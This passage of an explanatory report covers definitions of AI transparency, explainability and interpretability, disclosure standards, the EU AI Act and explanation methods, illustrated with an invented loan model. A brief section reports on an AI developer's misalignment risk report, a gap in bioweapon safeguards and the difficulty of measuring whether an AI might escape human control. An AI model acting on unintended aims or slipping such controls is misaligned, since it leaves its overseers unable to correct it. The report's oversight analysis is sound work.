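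In ISO/IEC's usage, accountability means being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. It therefore applies to people and organisations, and the bank cannot buy it as a software feature. Under ISO/IEC 38507 (2022), on the governance of AI, the governing body remains accountable for the organisation's use of AI. For the bank, that body would normally be the board.

The word "outcome" is a smaller source of confusion. In TS 6254 it means one of the options a system considers before choosing, such as "approve" or "refuse", but people who write about accountability for outcomes usually mean what happens to someone after the system chooses.

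### Other ways of dividing the properties

The OECD's AI Principles, which governments first adopted in 2019, cover transparency and explainability in one principle and accountability in another. According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable, according to their roles, for the systems' proper functioning. They should also ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that others can analyse the systems' outputs and get answers to inquiries.

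The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the European Commission's expert group on AI, include explainability, traceability and communication under a single transparency requirement. Accountability is a separate requirement that includes auditing and redress. The bank's log of which data and model version produced the 45% would count towards accountability under the OECD principles and towards transparency under the European guidelines. The bank needs only one log but should list it under both headings.

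Researchers define these terms differently again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the subject. One such constraint is monotonicity, which here could mean that another missed payment never lowers the estimated risk. Rudin uses "explainable" when someone builds a second model to explain a first, black-box model. Both terms describe models, so you can't tell from either one whether a loan officer understands a score.

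Other researchers use explanation to define interpretability. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whom Broniatowski also quotes, treat it as the ability "to explain or to present" output in terms a person can understand.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. NIST would call this explainability. A supplier could make progress on it and still have no evidence that loan officers understand the scores.

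The table sets these usages side by side. "Not covered" means that the definitions or field in question do not address the property.

| Source | Accountability | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Discussed but not defined | Information is available to people interacting with the system | A representation of the mechanism | What the output means for its purpose |
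| ISO/IEC 22989 | Being answerable for actions, decisions and performance | Appropriate information is made available | The system expresses the important factors behind its results | No subclause |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Listed as part of trustworthiness | Appropriate information is communicated | A given audience can comprehend the reasons | Part of explainability; "intrinsic" if the model itself is intelligible |
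| OECD principles | A separate principle, including traceability | Shares a principle with explainability | Shares a principle with transparency | No principle of its own |
| EU expert group | A separate requirement, including auditing and redress | A separate requirement, including traceability | Part of transparency | No requirement of its own |
| Rudin | Not covered | Not covered | A second model accounts for the first | The model's form is constrained to be useful or to fit domain knowledge |
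| Mechanistic interpretability | Not covered | Not covered | No fixed separate meaning | An account of the network's internal computation |

### One requirement, three readings

The bank's contract includes the sentence "The system shall be interpretable" without defining "interpretable" or specifying who must be able to interpret what. The evidence the supplier needs depends on how the bank specifies these.

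**NIST's reading** concerns the output, and the natural audience is the loan officers. The bank could give them a dozen invented applications with scores between 10% and 60%, and ask them to decide whether to lend in each case and estimate how many of 100 such applicants would default. This test doesn't depend on the form of the model, so a large neural network could pass.

**ISO/IEC's reading** has to rely on the umbrella term, because TS 6254 does not define interpretability separately. If the bank chooses refused applicants as the audience, it could show draft letters to people with similar backgrounds and ask them to state the reasons for the refusal in their own words. If the bank also wants those reasons to be rationales, the supplier has to show that they affected the score, for instance by rerunning the model with altered facts.

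**Rudin's reading** concerns the model itself. The supplier would hand over the formula and show that it obeys the agreed constraints, for example by proving that the score never falls as missed payments rise. If the bank also wants a formula that people can work through, it can use another ISO/IEC term, *simulatability*, which means people's ability to apply a model's criteria mentally and get its output. An analyst would calculate the scores for a few applications from the formula, and the bank would compare them with the software's scores.

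The same product can meet one definition and fail another. A one-page formula that officers misread meets Rudin's definition but not NIST's, while an unconstrained neural network used by well-trained officers meets NIST's but not Rudin's. If the two sides discover this only on delivery, each can claim in good faith that the contract supports its position.

A better clause would avoid the word. The bank could write, "Loan officers shall be able to tell from the score screen whether an applicant is above the cut-off, and how many of 100 such applicants would default." It would also specify a pass mark and how many officers to test. If the bank also wants a readable formula, it needs a second clause.

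### One term or several

The case for a single term is mainly practical. ISO/IEC chose one so that its guidance would help organisations comply with regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another". ITI prefers to keep the ISO term for interoperability. Without a shared term, a supplier with customers in several countries would have to maintain separate files for much the same work. The same account of how missed payments affect a credit score could help an engineer find a fault and provide the reason in a refusal letter.

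Broniatowski bases his argument for separate requirements on fuzzy-trace theory. He expects separate standards to let developers distinguish a system's technical design features from what it is supposed to do for its users. He also expects them to lead eventually to a measure of compliance with each standard.

Some evidence suggests that a simpler model does not by itself improve people's judgement. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which models with few features did not help people predict more accurately and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. A contract that required only a simple model would therefore not ensure better judgement.

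The argument for separate terms is stronger wherever a requirement leads to a test, a payment or a penalty, but an umbrella term still allows separate tests. ISO/IEC asks for a named audience and distinguishes rationales from justifications. The bank can file everything under "explainability" if that makes the paperwork easier, as long as it separately tests the mechanism, the stated reasons and the officers' understanding.

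## Disclosing information about the system

Transparency is easier to plan for than the other three properties because a bank can achieve much of it by writing things down. The bank has to decide who needs which information, write it down, make sure it reaches them, and check that it is true.

A sensible starting point is what each person has to decide. The loan officer deciding whether to rely on a score needs to know which applicants the model handles badly. The applicant needs to know that a model was involved and where to write, so that she can decide whether to dispute the refusal.

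An assessor needs to check separately whether the information reached applicants and whether it is true. To check that it reached them, the assessor could ask ten recently refused applicants whether they knew that a model had scored them. To check that it is true, the assessor could pick a few statements from the documents and try to confirm them in the bank's systems, for example by looking up which version of the model ran on the day of a refusal.

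### What to write down

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), lists things an organisation might disclose, called information elements. It groups them into four levels: the context around the system, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. The table shows some of these elements, named as in the standard, with invented entries for the loan model.

| Level | Information element | Entry for the loan model |
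|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | Officers no longer estimate the risk of default themselves; the bank told staff in January 2024 |
| Context | Consumer needs | Applicants can get the notice in large print or in Spanish |
| Context | Environmental disclosures | Scoring runs on one server; the supplier reports its electricity use each year |
| System | Basic information | Version 3.2, from an outside supplier, in use since March 2024 |
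| System | Governance | The head of consumer lending sets the 30% cut-off and reviews it every January |
| System | Intended purposes | To estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years |
| System | Functional limitations | Gives no score to applicants without a local credit history |
| System | Precluded uses | Mortgages; setting interest rates |
| System | Expected inputs and outputs | Application form and credit file in; a percentage out |
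| System | Logging and storing | The bank keeps the inputs, score, model version and cut-off for every decision for seven years |
| System | Human factors | Officers see the score next to the cut-off |
| System | Configuration management | Every change of version or cut-off needs two signatures and a date |
| System | Access to internal elements | The bank's auditor and the regulator may inspect the formula |
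| System | Comparison with alternative systems | A neural network tested on the same applicants would have avoided ten more defaults a year |
| Model | Type of technology used | A formula with 12 weighted inputs |
| Model | Dependence on other models | One input is a score from the credit agency's own model |
| Model | Procedure for building the model | The supplier fitted the weights in 2023; they do not change in use |
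| Model | Functional correctness | Of 1,000 past borrowers whom the model scores between 40% and 50%, 450 defaulted |
| Dataset | Data provenance | 80,000 personal loans that the bank made from 2016 to 2020 |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | Contains nobody whom the bank refused in those years |
| Dataset | Data preparation | The supplier removed 2,100 loans with missing repayment records |
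| Dataset | Dataset maintenance | The supplier has added no loans since 2023 |

Reading the entries together can reveal problems that no single entry shows. The bank now refuses everyone who scores above 30%, so it never finds out whether applicants like this one would have repaid. Its evidence about a score of 45% comes entirely from loans it made before it had the model, and gets older every year. An overall accuracy figure for the model would not show how limited this evidence is.

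The bank can't write all the entries itself. ISO/IEC made the taxonomy modular so that the documentation of one system can refer to the documentation of another. The supplier would describe the formula and how it prepared the data, and the bank would refer to that description and write its own account of the whole system. If the supplier also recommends the formula for car loans, which this bank doesn't offer, the bank can leave that use out.

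ISO/IEC mainly covers information about the system. It has less on the organisation's own decisions, such as the choice of the 30% cut-off, so the bank has to take particular care to record these decisions.

The taxonomy also sets no minimum for disclosure. ISO/IEC accepts that some elements won't apply to a given system, and that an organisation may weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each one. If a bank says it followed ISO/IEC 12792, an assessor should ask which elements it left out and why.

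### Scoring the result

IEEE standard 7001-2021 grades the transparency of autonomous systems, including ones that consist only of software, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An organisation gets a separate grade for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

For users, the levels are roughly these:

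1. Users have written information, such as a manual with example situations.
2. They also have interactive training material, so they can rehearse.
3. They can ask why the system did what it just did, and get a brief answer immediately.
4. They can ask what the system would do in a situation they describe.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

If the bank's officers have a manual and a practice version of the score screen, they are at level 2. A button that lists what raised the score most would take them to level 3. To reach level 4, the bank could let officers remove the two missed payments and see the new score. An assessor would still have to check the answers, because a button that lists false reasons looks the same as one that lists true ones.

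The applicant never operates the system, so she fits best with the general public. If nobody tells her about the model, her group's grade is 0, even if the officers' grade is 4. The bank should report the two grades side by side, because an average of 2 would describe neither group.

IEEE also intends the levels to be used before a system exists. The bank could specify level 3 for officers and level 1 for applicants in its contract with the supplier, and an assessor could later check whether each group received the level the bank ordered. Level 5 for everyone would be expensive, and an officer with forty applications to read may not want continuous commentary.

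### What Article 13 requires, and from when

If the bank lends in the European Union, the law will require some of this information. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system (here the supplier) must tell the deployer (the bank). It also requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Like the Act, *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) treats this as transparency, though in NIST's terms much of it concerns interpretability.

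The supplier must also provide instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They have to cover:

- who the provider is and how to contact it
- the system's intended purpose, and its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs
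- how to interpret the output, and what human oversight the system requires
- the computing resources and maintenance it needs, and its expected lifetime
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read its logs.

The instructions should make clear that this applicant's 45% score means the chance of default within two years, and that the supporting evidence comes from loans made by 2020. They do not need to explain the 30% cut-off, because the bank chose it. Article 13 gives the applicant no direct rights. Other articles cover telling people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and their right to an explanation.

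None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

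Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. Duties for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry.

A bank that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will still be using the model when the duties begin, but it may not be able to rely on them. The Act as passed in 2024 exempts most systems already on the market at the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. It is therefore safer to write the requirements of Article 13 into the contract.

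### Model cards and system cards

The bank might also use a general-purpose language model to draft its refusal letters. The model's developer can't know every way customers will use it, so its documentation has to be more general.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that states what a model is for, how its makers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their examples was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Other companies developed similar documents, and the AI Standards Hub mentions IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes alongside Google's cards.

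Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which are much longer and cover both the model and the safeguards around it. These cards focus on test results, such as what the model can do, how easily people can get it to break its rules, and whether it could help someone build a weapon. A bank can use a system card to rule out a model, but the card is unlikely to show whether the model correctly states the reasons for a refusal, so the bank has to test that on its own letters.

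### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large models that developers train once and others adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of these models on transparency since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was designed to show whether the industry was becoming more or less open over time.

Each developer gets a score out of 100, based on 100 indicators. In the latest edition, 34 concern the resources that went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers ask each company to report on its practices, look for the information themselves if it doesn't, and discuss the scores with the companies.

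| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) relied on reports from the developers, who published new information in them for 16.6 indicators on average.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of those, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

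Transparency probably did decline, but by less than the averages suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. All were scored on the same new indicators, so the indicators alone are unlikely to explain the largest falls.

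The 2025 scores averaged 78 for the top three companies, 36 for the middle seven and 15 for the bottom three. IBM scored 95. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can produce scores that overstate a model's ability.

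Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also reports the decline. It notes that no comparable data exist for tracking explainability over time.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its disclosures are true. The indicator for data size, for instance, measures only whether the developer disclosed it. The score also depends on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better. For the bank, a few individual indicators are more useful than the total. One is whether the developer publishes a log of changes to the model, which would help the bank notice if the model behind its letters had changed.

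### How disclosure goes wrong

A document can leave out evidence that would change a reader's mind. In August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part on misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend.

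The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version. Other readers have only the public version, so they cannot tell whether the passages Anthropic withheld would strengthen or weaken its case.

An accurate statement can also mislead. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A bank would do much the same by announcing that its model wrongly refused "fewer than one in ten" applicants when its own estimate was 9.9%.

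A complete document can be too long to be useful. Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages, which may suit a specialist reviewer but few other readers. The bank could test the supplier's manual by giving five loan officers ten minutes to find out from it whether the model can score someone who arrived from abroad last month.

Documents also go out of date, or describe a safeguard that part of the system never had. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report. During those eleven months, an outsider who read about the filters could not have known about the gap.

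An assessor can look for such gaps by testing the running system against its documents. At the bank, the assessor could submit an application for an invented person with no local credit history through every channel, including the website, the branches and any brokers. If any channel returns a score, the entry under "functional limitations" is false.

Some disclosures are very hard for outsiders to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines what California's law AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require developers to disclose about training data, such as whether it contains personal information. This is extremely difficult to check from the finished model alone, and it is hard to check how a developer collected or licensed its data without access to the whole dataset. The bank's data is easier to check because the loans came from its own records and its auditor can count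 them.

### Limits on disclosure, and access by audience

There are good reasons to withhold some information. The supplier's formula may be a trade secret. If the bank published the exact weights, fraudsters could work out which false details would lower their scores most. The training data contain the finances of 80,000 borrowers. ISO/IEC gives similar examples, such as proprietary source code and contracts that forbid disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

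These are reasons to keep particular information from particular people. Protecting the formula from competitors doesn't require hiding it from a regulator bound by confidentiality. The bank could publish the model's purpose, limitations and overall performance, tell each applicant what she needs to know about her own case, and let its auditor inspect the formula and the loan records on the bank's premises.

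Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach. In October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its assessments.

The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The objection is weaker for loans, because an auditor can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and readers know what the result means without seeing the borrowers' files. The public loses much more from evidence staying private when there is no agreed test.

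It also matters what the evaluator is allowed to publish. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

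Reviewers may also get the public version changed. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to reflect that review. A bank that keeps its formula confidential could give its auditor similar rights. The bank's public summary would list the elements it left out, and the auditor would be free to say whether any of these would change a reader's view of the model.

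## Explaining a single decision

The refused applicant wants to know why she scored 45%. How well the bank can answer depends on the type of model it chose before she applied. It could have chosen a legible model, whose decision process is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Or it could have chosen an opaque model and relied on a post hoc explanation, which comes from analysing the model after training.

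### The case for a legible model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand, which she calls interpretable, instead of explaining opaque ones.

Her main objection is that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

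An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

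Complexity also causes data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and a defendant could check the three rules herself.

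Rudin accepts that legible models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company would struggle to charge for a formula that fits on a page. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate legible model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the legible alternatives are, whereas NIST leaves that comparison to the bank.

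### How much accuracy a legible model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and legibility necessarily conflict. This matters because the usual objection to legible models is that they make more mistakes, and mistakes harm applicants too. When past records are limited, many different models usually predict about equally well, and Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably includes a legible model. This gives the bank a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

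Rudin also cites a 2018 contest run by FICO, a credit scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

In other studies of lending, complex models predicted default better than simple ones. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that ensembles, which combine many decision trees, consistently beat single trees and logistic regression. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and has been the standard in retail lending since the 1990s. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 AUC points. AUC is the chance that a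 model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

Logistic regression is no longer the best interpretable option, though. A generalised additive model fits a separate curve for each input, such as one showing how risk changes with income, and adds up the results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven commonly used ones on 20 tabular datasets (rows and columns, like the bank's). After 68,500 runs, it concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

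Opaque models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a bank's past records and a new application, they predict the outcome without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions on four collections of datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model, and CatBoost is an ensemble of trees.

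| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression (legible) | EBM (legible) | CatBoost (opaque) | TabICLv2 (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM came within 2 points of CatBoost in every comparison, but trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. For a bank that decides 10,000 applications a year, each point is 100 decisions. However, each model learned from at most 1,600 rows, so a bank with 80,000 past loans might see a different gap.

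Leaderboards can make the difference look larger because they count how often one model beats another, however narrowly. On the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), the best EBM entry had a rating of 1,292 and the top model 1,569, which implies that the top model would beat the EBM in about five of six comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a November 2026 ranking of 41 methods on the BeyondArena classification datasets. The leading foundation model had an average rank of 8.5, the best tree ensemble 18.7 and the best linear model 29.4.

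The gap can almost disappear on a particular problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an EBM on health survey data, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took over 19 minutes.

In some new designs, people can inspect only the last step of a prediction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model whose prediction is a weighted vote of past cases, with weights that people can inspect. The model came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues' method fits a small linear formula for each new case and trailed TabICLv2 by an average of 1.1 points. In both designs, a neural network determines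 which past cases count, so the bank could show the applicant the final calculation but not fully explain why her case got that calculation.

The bank can't learn from these averages what it would lose on its own applicants. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones, and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. The bank should try several legible models before giving up on them, because no single method is reliably best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 legible methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting which applicants will default.

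### Images and text

Legibility is harder with images and text. A single pixel isn't meaningful in the way that a column headed "income" is to a loan officer. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of their training pictures. A bird is classified as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles a typical sparrow's head. She reports that these classifiers were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

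Concept bottleneck models first estimate named concepts, such as wing colour, and then base their decisions on those alone. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this often makes them less accurate than opaque models, a shortfall *Chat-CBM* (2025) also reports. Developers can recover some accuracy by adding unnamed signals that bypass the concepts, but then the concepts no longer fully account for the decision.

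*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) concludes that legible language models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Developers are still scaling up legible designs. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, which uses more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier designs. For now, the bank can realistically use a legible model to score loans, but it will probably need an opaque one if it wants AI to draft letters.

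### Splitting the 45% by hand

Even a perfectly legible model can leave room for argument about why it refused someone. Suppose the bank's model uses only two facts: whether an applicant has high debt, and whether she has made late payments. This is the entire model:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt not high** | 10% | 15% |
| **High debt** | 20% | 45% |

The applicant has both risk factors, so she scores 45%. She wants to know how much of that is due to her debt.

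Her risk is 35 points higher than that of someone with neither factor. High debt alone adds 10 points and late payments alone add 5, for a total of 15. The other 20 points arise only when both factors are present. An attribution credits each input with a share of the output, so it has to divide those 20 points between the two factors somehow.

The best-known way of doing this uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP is a widely used method that applies them to AI models. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, notes how much each raises the risk, and averages over every possible order:

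- If debt comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and late payments then raise it from 20% to 45%. Debt gets 10 points and late payments get 25.
- If late payments come first, they raise the risk from 10% to 15%, and debt then raises it from 15% to 45%. Late payments get 5 points and debt gets 30.

Debt's share is therefore (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and late payments' share is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 points. The two shares add up to the 35-point rise.

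For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½.

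In effect, the method gives each factor the points it adds alone plus half of the 20 points they add only in combination. Splitting those 20 points equally is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the bank's table requires it.

### Changing the reference applicant

The calculation compared her with someone who had neither risk factor. Suppose the bank instead compares her with someone who has high debt but no late payments, and whose risk is 20%. Both applicants have high debt, so replacing the reference applicant's debt with hers doesn't change the risk. The calculation then attributes the full 25-point rise, from 20% to 45%, to late payments.

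Many SHAP calculations average over a sample of past applicants instead of using a single one. If half the sample had neither factor and half had high debt only, the average risk would be 15%, and the shares would be 10 points for debt and 20 for late payments. The model and the applicant are the same as in the first calculation, but the main factor has changed from debt to late payments.

The same thing happens in realistic credit models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) found that the leading factor in an applicant's score could change with the credit profiles used for comparison. A bank that reports each factor's share of a score should therefore state which profiles it used for comparison.

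### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without assigning each factor a share. The applicant would have scored 15% without high debt, or 20% without late payments. Both scores are below the 30% limit, so removing either factor alone would have changed the decision.

This answer depends on the limit. If the bank refused everyone above 18%, removing the debt would still be enough, but removing the late payments no longer would be. The shares in the attributions would stay the same, because they don't depend on the limit.

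She now has three answers, and could reasonably act differently on each.

| Explanation | Answer | What she might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, compared with someone who has neither factor | Debt 20 points, late payments 15 | Deal with the debt first |
| Shares, compared with someone who has high debt | Late payments 25 points, debt 0 | Paying off debt is pointless |
| Counterfactuals | Removing either factor is enough | Deal with whichever is easier |

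All three explanations are correct answers to different questions about the same four numbers. The first two divide the difference between her and a reference applicant into shares, so changing the reference applicant changes the shares. The third starts from her own application and shows what would get it approved. The conclusion in the second row is false. A share of zero means only that her debt doesn't distinguish her from that reference applicant, and reducing it enough would still bring her score down to 15%.

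If the applicant wants to know what to do next, the counterfactuals are the most direct answer, but the bank has to choose ones that fit her circumstances. She may be able to pay down her debt, but she can't remove genuine late payments from her record. If the late payments are somebody else's, correcting her file would be enough. Rudin objects to relying on counterfactuals for opaque models partly because the smallest change can differ from person to person and the bank may need to consider facts not in its data.

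None of these explanations shows that reducing her debt would make her more likely to repay. They describe how the model's score would change.

### Testing an explanation

An engineer can test an attribution much as they would test a rationale, by removing the inputs it credits and checking whether the output changes. In the example, removing the debt lowers the score by 30 points and removing the late payments lowers it by 25, so both factors matter. The drops add up to 55, more than 35, because each includes the 20 points that the factors add only when both are present. The engineer should therefore look for a clear change in the output, but not expect it to equal the share attributed to the factor.

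"Removing" an input from a file means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can spoil the test. If the engineer replaces the applicant's debt with the second reference applicant's, which is also high, the score stays at 45% and the misleading zero passes the test. Trying several values guards against this.

The engineer can also compare the Shapley values with LIME, another common method, which queries the model on cases near the applicant and fits a simple model to the results. If LIME used only her case and the two that differ from it by one factor, a straight-line fit would attribute 30 points to debt and 25 to late payments, compared with Shapley values of 20 and 15. Both methods give debt more weight, but the amounts differ. The fitted line would also predict an impossible risk of −10% for someone with neither factor. A local approximation can be badly wrong for cases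 further from the applicant's.

A third test is to make a small change to the application, such as adding $10 to the applicant's income, and generate the explanation again. Methods that sample at random can also be rerun on the same application. If the score barely moves but the main reason changes, the bank shouldn't present that reason as settled. Stability isn't sufficient either, since a method that gave every applicant the same reason would be stable.

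Eisenberg and colleagues ran tests of this kind on ten methods for explaining their own model. REAL-X did best at ordering inputs so that removing them steadily lowered the predicted probability, and its results changed least between similar cases. But it came last when a second model had to reproduce the prediction from only the inputs REAL-X selected, scoring 0.500 against 0.886 for the best method. Relying on any one of these tests could have led to the wrong choice of method.

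In the same study, a simplified version of the model did better on two of the explanation tests, although its accuracy was 76% instead of 90%. A bank comparing suppliers should ask for both accuracy and explanation test results.

A model can also be built to give misleading explanations, as Phillips and colleagues note, so the bank should not rely solely on a supplier's explanations of the supplier's own model.

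### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), researchers interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. They then compared six post hoc methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that people faced with conflicting explanations have little concrete evidence about which one to trust, if any.

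It helps to test explanation methods on tasks where the inputs that determine the outcome are already known. Eisenberg and colleagues created four artificial tasks of this kind and used several methods to explain TabICLv2's predictions on them. On a scale where 1 means that a method picked exactly the right inputs, LIME scored 0.96 on one task and a version of SHAP scored 0.56. On another task, they scored 0.52 and 0.53, so LIME's high score on the first task would not have predicted its score on the second. A low score can also occur because the model itself relied on the wrong inputs.

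*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This could keep a loan officer from getting conflicting reasons for a decision. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the bank would still need to test the reasons against the model.

### What attributions cannot reveal

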